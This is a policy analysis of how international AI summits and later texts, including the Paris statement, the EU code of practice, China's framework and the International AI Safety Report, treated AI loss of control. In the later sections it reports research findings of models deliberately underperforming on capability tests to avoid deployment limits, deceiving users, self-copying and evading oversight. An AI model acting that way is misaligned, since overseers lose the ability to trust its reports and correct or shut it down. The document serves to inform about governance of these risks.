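Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the new name in July 2024 on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024). "Safety", she said, "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were not just "meeting to meet". She did not want more voluntary commitments from companies. France would take stock of the existing ones and follow the work of the safety institutes. She hoped technical standards and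 public reporting would eventually replace unverified promises.

The agenda had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). Safety came under trust and had its own working group. Neuillé thought this theme continued the discussions from Bletchley and Seoul but was no longer the centre of the event. Days before the summit, France announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

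Bouverot also saw the danger differently from the Seoul ministers, who had written about what a model itself might be able or inclined to do. In the podcast, recorded on the day of the CrowdStrike software outage, she said that chatbots were not "critical systems" and that losing access to one was annoying but would not delay a flight. She argued that governments should look at particular uses, such as AI in the airline industry, and apply the kind of procedures those industries already had. A threshold for the model is less important if danger comes mainly from how people use it, which may be part of the reason France did so little with the thresholds.

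### Bouverot and "science fiction"

Shortly before the summit, Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The report combined two separate remarks from an interview. When the interviewer raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, she said there was "no evidence of that risk today". She described the period of the Bletchley summit, when ChatGPT was still new, as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

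She used the phrase more than once. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records her telling a committee of French deputies on 5 February 2025 that the more people understood and tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool rather than science fiction. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported that she said at the opening ceremony it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The contrast was evidently part of how France presented the summit, so the critics' version, though inexact, is a fair summary of her position.

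She may have meant that no existing system could escape human control, which was close to the position of the interim scientific report of May 2024. But if she meant that there was no relevant evidence at all, she was wrong, because the insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley had provided some.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Commentators often attribute the French agenda to national interest, and Bouverot said much of this openly. She told the deputies that France's clear economic objective was to put itself and Europe on the world map of AI. It would rely on its talent and on open-source models, which outside developers can run and adapt. She called the summit an occasion to promote French companies and products, and described a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese.

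Another stated reason was to include more countries. Bouverot said on the podcast that AI should not be a conversation "for the happy few" and that France wanted to help countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia gain access to computing power, data and training. She said she heard this request wherever she travelled.

Others inferred that France played down the dangers of frontier AI to protect these interests. Pouget argued that France's emphasis on openness was at least partly meant to oppose the American and British treatment of AI as a security matter. He noted that France had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail while trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. According to Neuillé, France and its allies had argued that the Act could destroy Mistral, the leading French developer. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Macron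 had used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

The best evidence for a link is a March 2024 report by a government-appointed commission that Bouverot co-chaired. Pouget writes that the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It also suggested that others were using these risks to justify barriers to entry that would favour already dominant companies, most of them American. A French official who believed this could have objected to the Seoul approach on both scientific and commercial grounds, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Bouverot did not cite protecting Mistral as a reason for moving away from safety, either on the podcast or before the deputies. France also addressed safety elsewhere, issuing a declaration with China in May 2024 that covered both safety and existential risks, according to Neuillé.

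### The French case and the critics' reply

France had good reasons to widen the agenda. In an article she published before the summit, Bouverot cited an International Energy Agency forecast that AI's energy consumption could grow tenfold by 2026. On the podcast, she estimated that AI would change about 80% of jobs, so workers, unions and employers would need to prepare. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry speaking for himself, told the deputies that AI strengthens the large companies that already control data, chips and talent. He added that there had been little debate about the low-paid workers in poorer countries who label the data.

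These problems were already visible, but governments had not made them central at Bletchley or Seoul. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had made a similar complaint in London during the Bletchley summit, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly patient to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* objects to the word "safety" itself, arguing that policymakers had adopted it because it was vague enough to cover real risks from AI models while placating people who feared human extinction.

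Critics replied that earlier summits had left France a specific task. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". RUSI objected that the programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit. Pouget, who had some sympathy for the French position, had warned in July 2024 that trying to go back on earlier agreements would probably antagonise allies.

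"Entirely" is an exaggeration, given the side event and the safety working group. The ministers had also set the French summit as the deadline without asking France to do the work, and 26 other countries missed it too. But France had endorsed the promise and controlled the agenda, and a proposal on thresholds would have fit Bouverot's stated top goal, to "focus on deliverables". The French arguments are convincing reasons to add energy and jobs to the programme, but they do not explain why thresholds had to be left to a side event.

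### India and the new US administration

India co-chaired the summit. Neuillé saw this as a way to give emerging countries a larger role in shaping AI policy. There is little public evidence of what India contributed to the agenda. The main changes probably came from France, since Bouverot had already described public interest AI and the future of work as priorities in July 2024.

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on safe AI. This came too late to explain the French redesign. When one deputy suggested that the word "efficient" in a session title echoed Elon Musk's new efficiency department, Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles long before, and not for political reasons.

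The change may have mattered more for the summit statement. Under Biden, the United States had endorsed the Seoul sentence on evading human oversight and chaired the network of safety institutes, so France could have expected American officials to object if the statement left the subject out. After 20 January, France had much less reason to expect an objection.

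## Paris, February 2025: a statement without loss of control, and two refusals to sign

France released the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit it co-chaired with India. The statement's six paragraphs contain no mention of AI systems that evade human oversight. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and news of both refusals broke on the same day. The text already lacked any such wording twelve days earlier, so the refusals don't show that either government had it removed. Neither government gave its absence as a reason for refusing.

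### Three versions of the text

Three versions of the statement are public, and they differ very little. Transformer published the draft of 30 January. On 7 February the EU Council's secretariat sent national delegations a second version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The third is the final text from the French president's office, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

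| Passage | 30 January | 7 February | 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Paragraph 4, on existing governance work | Governments take note of discussions in international forums | Governments "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance | Same as 30 January |
| Footnotes | None in the published copy | One, limiting the text to civil uses of AI | Three, including the same limit |
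| Paragraph 5, on safety | Full text | No change | No change |
| Signatories | None | None | 57 states and 15 organisations |

The sentence in paragraph 4 briefly mentioned a mapping that had actually been carried out, but the final version went back to the wording of 30 January. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, who chaired the working group for India and France, write that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to identify points of agreement. One delegation may have added the sentence and another objected, or two versions may have been in circulation at once. In either case, the sentence does not concern loss of control.

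EU member states had several chances to ask for more on safety. The European Commission negotiated for them, showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents, lists comments from Austria dated 31 January but does not reproduce them. On 4 February the Commission submitted a final version that took account of the feedback.

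All the member states approved it two days later. The only reservation in the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) came from Italy, which wanted more detail before deciding whether to join a planned platform for public interest AI. Other governments may have raised safety in their comments, but none insisted on it when they voted.

### What remained of safety

In paragraph 5, the governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in international cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". This is the only place the word "risks" appears in the statement. Information integrity is roughly whether people can rely on what they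 read, see and hear, so it covers problems such as deepfakes and disinformation.

The statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, the same total that Singh and colleagues counted for Carnegie India, but none of these uses refers to a particular danger from advanced models. "Safe" appears twice in lists of qualities that AI should have, along with "ethical" and "trustworthy". In paragraph 4, "safety" is one item in a list of questions for "global reflection" that also includes linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The other three uses are in paragraph 5, one of them in the name of the Bletchley summit.

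The governments praised earlier summits without committing themselves to anything they had agreed there. They could have reaffirmed the Seoul ministerial statement in a single clause, as they did with their commitment to the global dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel described in the UN's Global Digital Compact.

The "voluntary commitments" presumably include the companies' promise in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. The Paris statement refers to thresholds only in this indirect way and omits the ministers' own plan to work on them. Many of the companies had kept their promise to publish a safety framework, but CSIS reported that none presented its framework at the Paris summit.

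The Paris statement does not mention loss of control, frontier AI, severe risks, misuse, biological and chemical weapons, or human oversight. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although the report had come out shortly before the summit and the Seoul ministers had taken note of its interim version.

The missing weapons passage is a clue to the reason for the omissions. A government that only doubted whether AI could evade its overseers would have had no reason to drop biological weapons as well. The statement dropped the whole subject of severe risks, which fits a decision about the summit's purpose better than a dispute over loss of control.

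In the Paris statement, the governments did not name loss of control, so they did not explain how it might arise, call it severe or give anyone a task because of it. Even the cautious Bletchley wording on "issues of control" had gone further. The closest the Paris statement came to assigning a task was its support for the UN scientific panel, which could choose to study loss of control.

### What the dates show

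Paragraph 5 is identical in all three versions. France had settled it by 30 January, so the refusals announced on 11 February did not change it. The text already lacked loss-of-control wording when the two governments declined to sign.

The published drafts don't show what happened before 30 January. On 14 January, six days before Donald Trump took office, the Commission showed member states the first draft on record. A second followed on 21 January. Neither is public. If the first draft already lacked the Seoul wording, France had left it out while Joe Biden was still president, and the new administration had no official part in the decision. If the wording was removed between 14 and 30 January, American pressure is a serious possibility, although other governments were commenting on the text in the same fortnight.

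On the available evidence, France probably never included the wording. It had chosen its agenda months before the American election, and its envoy had publicly played down the danger. The complaints that journalists attributed to American officials concerned other passages. According to a press report reposted by Storyfa, the United States had pushed to remove the passages on "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and on "taking into account international frameworks". All of these appear in both the draft of 30 January and the final text.

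A government with enough influence to have loss of control struck out in late January might have been expected to get its way on some of those words too. But France could have cared little about loss of control and given way on it easily, while defending "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are in the statement's title. Only the earlier drafts could settle the matter.

### Why the United States refused

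The American government did not publish its reasons for not signing. Reuters reported that it offered no immediate explanation, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give one. The best official evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit on 11 February.

Vance told the delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", in a recording included in Shivaram's (2025) report for NPR. He said that AI safety had been the title of a conference a couple of years before, and that he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He criticised two EU laws, one on online platforms and one on data protection. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states,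 which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW.

This does not quite explain the refusal, because Vance was attacking regulation and the Paris statement contains almost none. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) summed up the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. The point about accords fits the statement better, because in it the governments list the work of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, and call for more coordination among such efforts.

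Press reports of the American objections support this reading. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An analysis in Worldcrunch argued that the dispute over vocabulary was a symptom of a disagreement over worldview, since the new administration was abandoning multilateral diplomacy in general.

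China's participation may also have contributed to the US refusal to sign. Worldcrunch reported that Vance left the official dinner just before Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing began to speak. But the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023, so any objection to signing with China would have come only from the new administration.

None of these reports mentions an American complaint about the safety paragraph. That proves little, because the paragraph was so mild that it left little to complain about. Vice President Vance set safety aside at the start of his speech, and his administration would probably have resisted the Seoul sentence if France had proposed it. CSIS pointed out that Vance and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, agreed on giving less attention to risks and more to opportunity and investment. They disagreed publicly over regulation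 and international cooperation, but their governments were quite close on whether to discuss severe risks.

### Why Britain refused

Britain explained its decision not to sign several times in nearly the same words. A spokesperson said on 11 February that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. A minister, Vallance (2025), repeated both objections on 26 February in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords, and said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team throughout the summit. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the objections in a letter on 24 July.

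These explanations can't be tested because they don't identify the wording the government objected to. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that on 29 April Baroness Kramer asked Vallance in the Lords which words the government had wanted removed, and that he offered to write to her with "the precise details". Twycross's letter to a different peer three months later contains no such details. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

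Many observers concluded that Britain had found the statement too weak. The Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign". Davies (2025) quotes him at greater length in *'Devoid of any meaning'*.

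British officials did say that the text should have gone further on national security, but that term usually brings to mind hostile states, terrorism and cyberattacks, which mostly involve people misusing AI. The spokesperson and both ministers did not mention frontier AI, thresholds or systems that evade human oversight, although Britain had promoted wording on all three in Seoul nine months earlier. If the government had refused to sign in order to defend that wording, it could easily have said so.

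Press coverage blurred the distinction. The Press Association story published by LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), described the British concern as "national safety", a phrase that does not appear in the government's own explanation.

As a further reason for not signing, Downing Street said the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). That it put opportunity first suggests a lack of safety was not its only complaint.

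The rival explanation is that Britain followed Washington. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) records that, before the refusal was official, journalists were already reporting that Britain would not sign because the United States had raised concerns. Britain also had a plausible motive, since Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with his administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the decision as a reversal, given the governing Labour Party's earlier plan to regulate AI.

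The British government denied that it had sided with the new US administration. A Downing Street spokesperson said "This isn't about the US", and Alex Norris, a minister, answered "No" when Sky News asked whether Britain had done so. These denials are weak evidence because the government would have made them whether or not they were true.

Britain's endorsement of other agreements at the summit is better evidence. One was on sustainability, a theme the Americans reportedly wanted out of the main statement, so British officials do not seem to have shared the American objections to the text. They could still have thought it unwise to endorse a document the United States had rejected.

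The two explanations can be combined, as Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had done the week before the summit. He told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. He thought that endorsing it would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if the administration refused, Britain should "strongly consider" refusing too. Ministers may have reasoned the same way, since a government that thought the statement thin could refuse it much more easily once the Americans had done so. No public document confirms this. The British explanations do not show that the missing Seoul wording played any part in the decision.

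### Who endorsed the statement

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 64. The Élysée's list has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, so the number of states is 57. The other 15 are organisations, among them the UN, the European Commission, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

A later copy of the list, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, adds Cambodia and removes the duplicate. It gives 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, or 60 entries. Most of the lower figures in the press can be traced to these two lists:

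- LBC reported 57 countries and named the Vatican separately. That makes 58 states, which matches the Canadian list.
- The 58 in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) match either the Canadian list or the first list with Estonia counted twice.
- The BBC's "60 countries" are probably the 60 entries on the Canadian list, with the two unions counted as countries. The Law Gazette seems to have counted the unions twice, since it reported 60 national governments as well as the EU and the African Union.

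The higher figures are harder to explain. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* and The Wire reported 61 countries, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two unions, making 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. Some governments presumably joined after the Canadian copy appeared.

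Of the 27 countries that had endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, 21 are on the Canadian list, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. These 21 had accepted the sentence on evading human oversight and now endorsed a text that left the subject out. The six missing countries are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four attracted far less attention and may have had nothing to do with the wording.

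China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Paris statement. All three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. China's signature in Paris weakens one possible explanation for why it stayed out of the Seoul statement, that it objected to the references to human rights law, because paragraph 4 of the Paris statement also calls for respect for human rights law. China might also have objected to thresholds and outside evaluation of models, which are not in the Paris text.

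India endorsed the statement as co-chair. According to The Wire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called in Paris for "governance and standards" that would manage risks and uphold shared values. He said more about risk than Vance was willing to, but spoke too generally to show whether India still supported the sentence it had accepted in Seoul.

### Criticism, and what the organisers said

Before the summit, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and ignored the security risks of superintelligent systems. The safety paragraph did not change, so his objection also applies to the final statement. The Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign, according to CSIS. After the summit, Tegmark described the text as "appeasing words that lack substance".

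Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He referred to the "loss of control" scenarios in the new scientific report and cited Anthropic's finding that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, even after seemingly innocuous training, if developers are not very careful. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers, including autonomy. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI, but these measures would have applied to Anthropic too.

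CSIS described Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, as "omnipresent" at the side events, where he discussed the risks of the most powerful models. Some of those events dealt specifically with loss of human control, so experts and campaigners in Paris were debating the subject on the same days that leaders adopted a statement without it.

Other critics were disappointed for different reasons. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms, and that the summit should have given more attention to unequal access to computing power. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford, writing in *Expert Comment*, welcomed the move away from AI safety but also thought the summit had missed an opportunity. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate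 on existing work at the UN and elsewhere.

Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique gave Davies a more forgiving explanation. When so many countries draft a text together, she said, the search for wording they can all accept often produces a weak text. The Paris summit was larger than the others, with more than 1,000 participants.

This is not a very convincing explanation for the missing wording on control. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 45 had either endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul wording themselves or belonged to the EU, which had endorsed both. Only 13, including Norway, South Africa and Thailand, had never been party to such wording. China, India and Brazil had accepted the cautious Bletchley phrase "issues of control", and France could have proposed it again at little diplomatic risk.

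Macron came closest to answering the critics, but he was defending rules in reply to Vance and did not explain why France had left severe risks out of the statement. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit. According to DW, he said in his closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that trustworthy AI needed regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the summit's focus on action was "exactly what we need right now".

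## March 2025 to early 2026: loss of control in other official texts

After the Paris summit, governments kept lending their names and resources to texts on loss of control, but their leaders and ministers had not negotiated most of these texts with each other. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the subject appeared in a scientific report with advisers from about 30 countries, EU guidance for AI companies, a Chinese framework for AI standards and an international research agenda. The main AI texts that G7 leaders and the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025 did not mention it.

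### The scientific report and the missing American name

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted "modest advancement" since May 2024 in the capabilities a system would need to undermine human control, and warned that managing the danger could take substantial preparation.

In the second edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues list "oversight evasion" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, alongside persuasion and autonomous replication and adaptation. In tests of steps toward self-copying, two models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require of new customers. In other experiments, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

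Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, while the summits were broadening their scope.

On the four questions, the report names the hazard, explains at length how it could arise, and treats it as potentially severe but uncertain. It assigns no tasks because it makes no policy recommendations. It does describe unfinished work, saying it remained difficult to assess the thresholds at which a model would be likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". The Seoul ministers had hoped for proposals on thresholds a year earlier.

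The United States supported the first edition, which names its Commerce Department, but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier versions and then declined to add their country's name to the final one. The department did not explain the decision. It may have objected to the content, or the refusal may have had little to do with AI, since the administration was also leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement at the time.

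Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, 26 nominated someone to the second edition's advisory panel. So did Brazil, China and Ireland, which had not endorsed the statement. Nominating a panel member is weaker than endorsement, since members "provided technical feedback only", but none of these governments objected to the subject strongly enough to stay away.

India went a little further. In a foreword, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and highlighted dangerous-capability thresholds as a practical approach, but he did not mention loss of control. The foreword appeared in the same month as his government's summit declaration, which did not contain the word "safety".

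### The EU code of practice

When the EU endorsed the Paris statement, independent experts appointed by the European Commission were already drafting a code for AI companies that covered loss of control. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society). Companies can follow the code to show that they comply.

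The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every participating company must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the definition in the scientific report because it also covers cases where people lose that ability only briefly and recover it with little harm. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking.

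A company that follows the code has to do the following before it puts a model on the market:

- write scenarios for how each of the four risks could materialise
- test the model and estimate the risk
- compare the result with criteria it has set in advance
- add safeguards and reassess if the risk is unacceptable
- report what it has done to the EU's AI Office.

Samwald and colleagues also treat the model as a possible adversary. In the glossary, they define "insider threats" to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. They suggest that evaluators measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight during testing.

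All four answers are therefore yes, and the task is backed by law. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must comply with the AI Act in another way.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, already listed loss of control as one of six systemic risks, so the subject was not added in reaction to the Paris summit. By the final version, the experts had cut the list to four. They kept loss of control and added part of another category to it, the use of AI to automate AI research.

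The Commission also named "risks related to loss of control over the model" in its press release on the code, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported. In August 2025 the Commission and a board of representatives from member states, including France, accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. European governments had left loss of control out of a summit statement six months earlier, but they could evidently accept it in regulation.

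### China's framework

China had not endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, but its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, produced under the guidance of its internet regulator, describes loss of control in far more dramatic terms. TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's AI standards, released the framework on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that China's national computer emergency response centre co-published it, and that leading research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

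Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the main passage in Chinese and English. According to the passage, AI might in future undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", obtain outside resources, copy itself and become self-aware. It might then seek power and pose "risks of competing with humanity for control". Bengio and colleagues instead define the relevant capabilities by a system's observable behaviour, without assuming anything about consciousness.

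The framework also calls for preventing risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity", which is stronger wording than "severe". It proposes that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In the English text, developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required", and the framework as a whole is not binding.

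It may still have practical consequences. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. According to SESEC, the framework has five grades, from low to "extremely serious", and a system's grade depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. This scheme is closer to a working set of thresholds than anything the Seoul governments produced jointly, though Sheehan and Singer find it rather general.

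It is harder to judge how seriously China's leaders take the passage. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and control of political content has driven most of the country's binding AI rules. China Daily (2025) quoted a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". The commentary appeared on the regulator's own website, so his praise was hardly independent.

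Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience. It came out during China's cybersecurity week. At the UN the following week, China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Much like the EU, China thus addressed development in its diplomacy and loss of control in technical guidance at home.

### Singapore, the G7 and the UN

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Research in the third area, such as work on monitoring systems and intervening when they misbehave, addresses the problem the Seoul ministers had described.

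Government representatives took part alongside researchers and companies, but the priorities are the participants' own and do not commit any state. The same applies to the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include people from India's IT ministry, the EU AI Office, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

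Leaders said much less about loss of control when they wrote together. At their summit in Canada in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity. They wrote about helping public services and small businesses adopt AI, and about the energy it needs, but did not mention loss of control. All seven countries had endorsed paragraph 1.4 in Seoul a year earlier. The difficulty of agreeing on wording in a large and varied group, which some people offered as an excuse for the Paris statement, cannot explain this omission.

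On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's task is to assess evidence on the risks, opportunities and effects of non-military AI. The resolution lists "human oversight" among the topics for the Dialogue, but only as a general principle, as the Bletchley Declaration did, and does not address systems that evade their overseers.

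The resolution therefore answers none of the four questions, but it set up a body that could. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in 2026 and had the panel's first report to consider, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). UN members handle military AI separately. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

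### New names for the institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications. The examples it gave all involved people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

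In Britain, the public explanation changed more than the research did, and the institute continued to study loss of control. The self-copying tests that Bengio and colleagues describe are its work, published under its new name, and they concern the third means of evasion in paragraph 1.4. The institute also supplied most of the secretariat for the second edition of the scientific report.

The United States made a larger change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Scientists had demonstrated only parts of a loss-of-control scenario, and only in laboratories, so the wording gave the centre a reason to give the subject lower priority without forbidding work on it. A month later, the White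 House's AI Action Plan called for a research programme on AI interpretability and control systems, with the centre as a partner. The administration was willing to fund technical work on keeping AI under control while avoiding the vocabulary of safety in diplomacy.

In the United States, California has put the term into law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, notes that the state's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier AI developers must identify and report. The Playbook also criticizes the lack of a clear common definition in AI research and other safety-critical industries, so companies and officials may disagree about when such an incident has happened.

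The international network changed its name last, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name fits its members' work on testing methods since the San Francisco meeting. Japan and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

### Whether any of these texts come from Seoul

The later texts share a good deal of vocabulary with paragraph 1.4.

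| Seoul, paragraph 1.4 | EU code, Samwald and colleagues | China's Framework 2.0, passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS | 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evade human oversight" | "capabilities to evade human oversight" | "competing with humanity for control" | "oversight evasion" |
| "capability or propensity" | Separate lists of capabilities and propensities | No such distinction | Separate discussions of each |
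| Manipulation and deception | "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" | No match | Persuasion and deceptive outputs |
| "autonomous replication and adaptation" | "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve" | "replicate itself" | The same term |

The EU code has the closest match, the phrase "evade human oversight." The phrase is not in the November 2024 draft's list of dangerous capabilities, so it was added in the eight months before publication. It might have come from the Seoul ministerial statement, but in the appendix where it appears, Samwald and colleagues refer only to "international approaches."

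A common source is at least as likely. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-wrote with others, had used nearly the same words in 2023, and both helped to lead the drafting of the code. Bengio's interim scientific report had also discussed autonomous replication before the ministers met. The first version of China's framework, from September 2024, already contained a warning about AI that copies itself and tries to take control from people. The framework's emphasis on self-awareness and a struggle for power has no counterpart in the Seoul text.

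No published evidence shows that any of these texts draws on paragraph 1.4. The evidence of a link to the Bletchley Declaration is much better. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which Samwald and colleagues cite as a basis for their list of risks, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those exact words appear in the Declaration, and the recital attributes the concern to "international approaches". EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers agreed paragraph 1.4, so the Seoul wording came too late to be included.

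### Whether summit wording has effects

One can reasonably argue that none of this summit language matters. The EU regulated loss of control while endorsing a Paris statement that omitted it, and China wrote about it without having accepted the Seoul text. The British institute continued its tests. A campaigner who spent 2025 trying to restore one sentence to a declaration might have achieved more by submitting comments on the EU code.

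Recital 110 is the best evidence on the other side. Within seven months of diplomats writing a non-binding phrase, EU lawmakers had put it into a law that governs some of the world's largest companies. They might have covered the danger anyway, since their own advisers knew the research, but 28 countries had already accepted the phrase, and quoting it was easier than defending a new one. Bletchley also produced the mandate for the scientific report, which has continued even though some of the governments that commissioned it have lost interest.

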